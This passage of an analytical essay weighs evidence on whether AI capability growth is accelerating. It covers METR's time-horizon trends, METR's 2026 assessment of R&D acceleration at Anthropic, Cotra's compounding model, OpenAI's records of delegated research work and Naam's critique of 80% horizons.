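These studies used different tasks and different ways of determining how long the tasks take people. In some, programs checked the answers, and in another, experienced workers did. Since growth was fast in nearly all of them, the pace METR measured is unlikely to be an accident of its task selection. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months AISI found for its own hacking tasks. Some overlap in subject is expected because METR's tasks also include cybersecurity.

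Agreement between the series is much weaker evidence about curvature, because most of them measure the same models. Opus 4.6 has the last and longest horizon in the WeirdML series, has one of the two longest in Lyptus's, and is near the top on Project Euler. Its 12-hour estimate also raised the end of METR's TH1.1 chart. If Anthropic had released it three months later, all four charts would have looked less steep at the end. Testing ten models on five task sets reduces the error from the choice of tasks, but still provides only ten release dates for estimating curvature.

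The models also share training methods. Reasoning models and larger-scale reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time in every field, so we can't tell from a bend in all the series whether those methods changed the growth rate once or growth is accelerating for a deeper reason. METR also points out that people may tend to create benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make growth look faster than it is across work in general.

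Self-driving is the main exception in METR's comparison because it depends on different models and its time horizon grew far more slowly. But METR had to rely on surveys and tracking apps for Tesla's software, and it thinks Tesla's rival Waymo, which lacks suitable public data, is probably far ahead. This single series is therefore too weak to establish how fast AI improves outside language models.

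### Answers without written reasoning

Making models answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, is one way to separate the effect of reasoning models from other progress. A June 2026 study that did this found much slower growth in time horizons, with doubling times of 246 to 387 days (about 8 to 13 months) depending on the category of task. An exponential fitted slightly better than a hyperbola, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.82. The difference is too small to rule out gentle acceleration, but the data contain no evidence for it.

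The result suggests that much of the speed-up since 2024 came through written reasoning. If AI assistance had already made AI research much faster in general, answers given without written reasoning should have improved faster too. This favours a shift to a faster exponential, rather than feedback from AI-assisted research, as the explanation for the growth so far.

The gain from reasoning is better described as a second source of growth than as a single jump. If horizons double every 4 months with reasoning and every 8 to 13 months without it, the ratio between them grows about three- to fourfold each year. After a single jump, the ratio would have stayed the same. This second source may continue for some time before it runs out. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that it will run out in 2026 or 2027, but tests of models that answer immediately can't check that forecast, because they exclude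 reasoning.

The result also does not rule out intrinsic acceleration, which Lifland expects mainly at task lengths of weeks or months. Few tasks that long can be done without writing out intermediate steps. Companies have less reason to train models to answer immediately now that reasoning works better, which may explain part of the slower growth.

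## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies use their new models before anyone else does, so if AI assistance is already speeding up AI research, the effect should appear there first. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That month, OpenAI published records of its researchers' daily work that imply much shorter time horizons than METR's chart does.

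### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

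METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement behind this conclusion is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

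Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

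Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could at least show the scores behind the 1.9 figure, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

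Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research were close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

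### A jump, a bend or a curve

A single switch to a faster exponential could again explain the doubled pace. The 1.9 figure is the ratio of the slopes of two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after. A year of data after the break is too little to show whether the newer line is bending upwards.

Taken alone, the scores of Anthropic's public models would fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the internal models' scores rule this out ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Including those models and other recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump may still account for part of the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times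 the earlier one also matched the scores well. A jump raises the scores only once, so only the steeper slope would keep shortening the time to later milestones.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. In a comment added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's best scores on the ordinary ECI. OpenAI accounted for most of the industry-wide speed-up in 2024. Anthropic's scores showed no speed-up that year, but a similar one in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, possibly when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and progress in the best available models did not speed up twice, to four times its original pace.

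This explanation partly overlaps with METR's, since METR also suspects that something other than AI assistance helped start Anthropic's speed-up. The two explanations differ on what sustains the speed-up now, and METR's evidence on that point is mostly redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's trend should stay straight at its new slope, whereas continuing feedback from AI-assisted research should make it steeper during 2027.

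### How the speed-up could compound

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Like the model of Whitfill and colleagues, Cotra's account has effective compute growing through both more training compute and better algorithms, and it calls the better algorithms "compute multipliers".

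If the multipliers supplied a share s of the old growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast as before for the total growth rate to double. That is three times as fast if s is one-half and 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

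Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb–Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics, in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of progress in multipliers ∝ (experimental compute)^½ × (labour)^½

If experimental compute stays on its old path, a two- to threefold increase on the left side of the equation requires four to nine times as much labour. This result depends heavily on the equal exponents. Speeding up the multipliers by a factor of 2.5 would take about six times as much labour with an exponent of 0.5, nearly four times with 0.7, and 21 times with 0.3.

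Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After accounting for several months of this effect, Cotra guesses that AI is now speeding up labour about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

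Better models then compound the gains by speeding up research on their successors. Cotra's subtitle gives the naive extrapolation as superintelligence within a year. To see how the date could be so early, suppose Anthropic made as much progress in the past 12 months as it used to make in two years, and each further step of that size doubles the pace. The next step would take six months, the one after it three, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series would fit into 12 months. This is the hyperbolic curve with r = 0.5, far steeper than anything AI 2027 assumed for the time horizon itself. If each step raised the pace by only 10%, the next one would take about 11 months, and the change would be hard to see in a year of data.

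The AECI scores don't show which of these is closer. The size of each further gain depends on the race against diminishing returns described earlier, and two of the inputs are disputed.

One possible cause is growth in experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, thinks in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that compute for experiments is a likely driver. In Cotra's formula, if Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its old trend implied, the increase in labour needed for a 2.5-fold speed-up would fall from about sixfold to threefold. The feedback would be correspondingly weaker, because AI assistance doesn't supply the extra chips. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, which doesn't show whether AI researchers could produce systems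 that surpass people in every field.

The other question is how long compute will remain plentiful enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that a doubling driven by labour rules out the view that experiments already tightly limit progress. But Davidson had always found it more plausible that they would do so later, and sees the doubling as only a minor reason to expect less of a bottleneck. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the relevant analysis is redacted.

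Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless revised their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in their AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They now expect an AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

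Much of that change doesn't depend on compounding. Extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, puts the milestone by the end of 2027. An exponential fitted to self-reported gains in labour puts it in mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold figure, the median date moved to February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May, the predictions became later again. Their update supports superexponential growth, but it is equally evidence that a faster exponential could be enough to produce very early dates.

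### What a doubled pace would do to time horizons

The AECI isn't measured in hours, so a comparison with METR's chart needs an assumption. The simplest is that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the index. It held roughly in 2024, when the growth rates of both about doubled. Starting from a doubling time of four months, the different estimates then give:

| Estimate of the speed-up | Pace relative to before | Implied doubling time |
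|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from alternative analyses | 1.1 | 3.6 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 2.9 months |
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 | 2.1 months |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2.7 to 1.4 months |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 | 3.1 to 1.3 months |

METR's public estimate from time horizons is 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. A doubled pace is therefore right at the edge of that interval, and the central estimate corresponds to almost no speed-up.

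The longest measured horizons show the same conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Doubling every two months would have raised the best horizon to 320 hours a year later, while doubling every four months would have raised it to 40, which is about what METR measured. A full year may be too long to count, because OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra internally by August, but even nine months of two-month doublings would give about 110 hours.

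Part of the conflict may come from the choice of models. METR's chart follows the best model from any developer, and GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's, so the fairer comparison uses the 1.4 for all developers. That gives about 90 hours after a year, slightly more than twice the measurement. The horizon of Anthropic's own models did grow faster for a while. It doubled about every 3.6 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, then every 2.7 months or less from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. But the error bars on the last two models are so wide that this is only a hint. The AECI also includes internal models that are not on the public chart.

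A recent acceleration may also not show up in a trend line fitted to a long period. If horizons had doubled every four months from March 2024 to October 2025 and every two months for the next 13 months, they would have doubled 11.25 times in 32 months, or once every 2.8 months on average. A trend line fitted to the whole period would fall well inside METR's public interval, even though the pace had doubled in the last 13 months.

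The AECI may also have stopped tracking the time horizon. Anthropic's models could have improved faster on some of the benchmarks behind the AECI than on METR's long tasks. If each doubling of the horizon now takes more improvement than before, which is the opposite of intrinsic acceleration, the AECI could rise twice as fast while horizons kept growing at their old pace. The public data aren't enough to distinguish this from the other explanations, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the AECI result applies to METR's time horizons.

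### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI has measured how well agents do the real work its researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and a follow-up with the same main title came out on 18 November. An AI classifier reads session records, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. On tasks of two to four hours, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

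In the September data, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the 46% figure because the intern is supposed to work under human direction.

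On METR's success curve, a rise from 23% to 46% is substantial even compared with a horizon that doubles every few months. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a 2.9-fold increase. The number of horizon doublings this represents depends on the curve's slope, β. The table shows the success rate that each doubling time would predict for October, starting from 23% in March.

| Slope of the success curve | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 2-month doubling |
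|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 37% | 50% | 77% |
| β = 0.8 | 34% | 44% | 67% |
| β = 0.6 | 31% | 38% | 56% |

If the slope is between about 0.8 and 1, as METR finds on its own tasks, OpenAI's 46% fits a doubling time of roughly four months. The 46% is too high for the old seven-month pace and much too low for a two-month pace. A flatter slope of 0.6 would mean a doubling every 2.8 months. The records of everyday work therefore support the fast pace on METR's chart, but they don't show OpenAI's agents speeding up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's did. Because the records include only two dates, they can't show whether doubling times shrank in between.

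### Naam's critique

The same records look very different at a stricter success rate of 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% time horizons derived from OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with those expected from METR's chart. Naam calculates the expected horizons by converting each model's ECI score into a time horizon. The expected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The values from AI 2027's original scenario are more than 100 times longer than either company's.

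Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. By 1 September the extrapolated frontier was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

Some of the 133-fold gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra, converted to 80% success, corresponds to seven to ten hours, so the extrapolated 26.7 hours was roughly three times too long, even though it was for a date more than two months earlier. OpenAI's 12 minutes is still 35 to 50 times shorter than seven to ten hours. ErnestScribbler's worst-case systematic error in METR's human times, a factor of 2.3, is far too small to explain that difference.

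Real differences between researchers' requests and METR's tasks explain more. A request may be vaguer and depend on undocumented code. Naam makes this point about benchmarks generally, and credits METR with recognising it. The human times may also not be comparable, since a job that takes one of OpenAI's own researchers an hour might take METR's newcomers several.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible for the agent, because it lacks access to a system or the researcher changed their mind. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On a success curve with β = 1, the 80% horizon falls from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a sixteenth. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon. Naam replies to the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum,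 but the sensitivity is a property of the measure. It helps to explain how OpenAI's agents can complete nearly half of their two- to four-hour tasks yet have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

Like a constant error in human times, a constant 33-fold gap would shift the trend line without changing how fast the horizon grows. The gap equals five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would run about 20 months behind the benchmark. That delay would matter a great deal for forecasting automation, but it would not affect whether growth is superexponential.

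Naam's case for slower growth therefore depends on the change from June to October. Four months is about one doubling at METR's public rate, and an error of half a doubling in either month's estimate could make normal growth look stalled or unusually fast. Success rates on two- to four-hour tasks, over a slightly longer period, grew at about METR's pace. Naam's slow 80% horizon and the faster rise in these success rates can both be accurate if agents got better at hard tasks but kept failing a share of short ones.

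Any trend in these records is uncertain because what researchers delegate changes over time. People hand over more ambitious work as agents improve, and OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. If so, growth would be faster than the records show.

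The mix could also have shifted toward easier tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding for inference (the running of finished models). Moving a tenth of all tasks from inference coding to checks would raise the average success rate by more than five percentage points even if no agent improved. OpenAI did see a notable increase in the monitoring of runs between January and August. But the mix alone could lift success from 23% to 46% only if over 40% of all tasks moved from inference coding to checks, so most of the rise is probably real improvement.

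Two more features of the data affect the comparison. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and those sessions may involve the vaguest requests, on which agents do worst. From 7 August, OpenAI also restricted its Astra model to high-security research environments, so some researchers may have used weaker agents during part of Naam's four months.

Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has published nothing as detailed. Naam also addresses the objection that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Similar records from Anthropic, broken down by task length and month, would test METR's estimate more directly than another benchmark could.

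### Costly tasks and slow feedback

Results on METR's own tasks give some support to the idea that harder conditions shorten time horizons more than they slow their growth. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do worse on costlier tasks, but their horizons on those tasks double at a similar rate. If that holds for work inside companies, Naam's gap mostly means that agents will reach a given time horizon later there.

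Kinniment and colleagues found that agents appear to lag behind experts where good judgment matters and feedback is slow. The way companies train models is a plausible reason. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check, but is much harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluations, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that much more work was needed to understand how far short they fall.

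OpenAI's researchers seem to delegate accordingly. All types of agent use grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of agents' output. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

This matters for Cotra's argument because a tenfold gain in labour can't keep compounding if agents do the remaining tenth of the work badly. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also depends on how well AI does that work. In the median run of their model that fits METR's speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, but they inferred this from the pace of progress and did not test it. METR tested judgment directly with an evaluation-design task, which models mostly failed. That task is a narrow basis for a conclusion about research as a whole, but it concerns the part of the feedback loop with the least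 evidence of acceleration.
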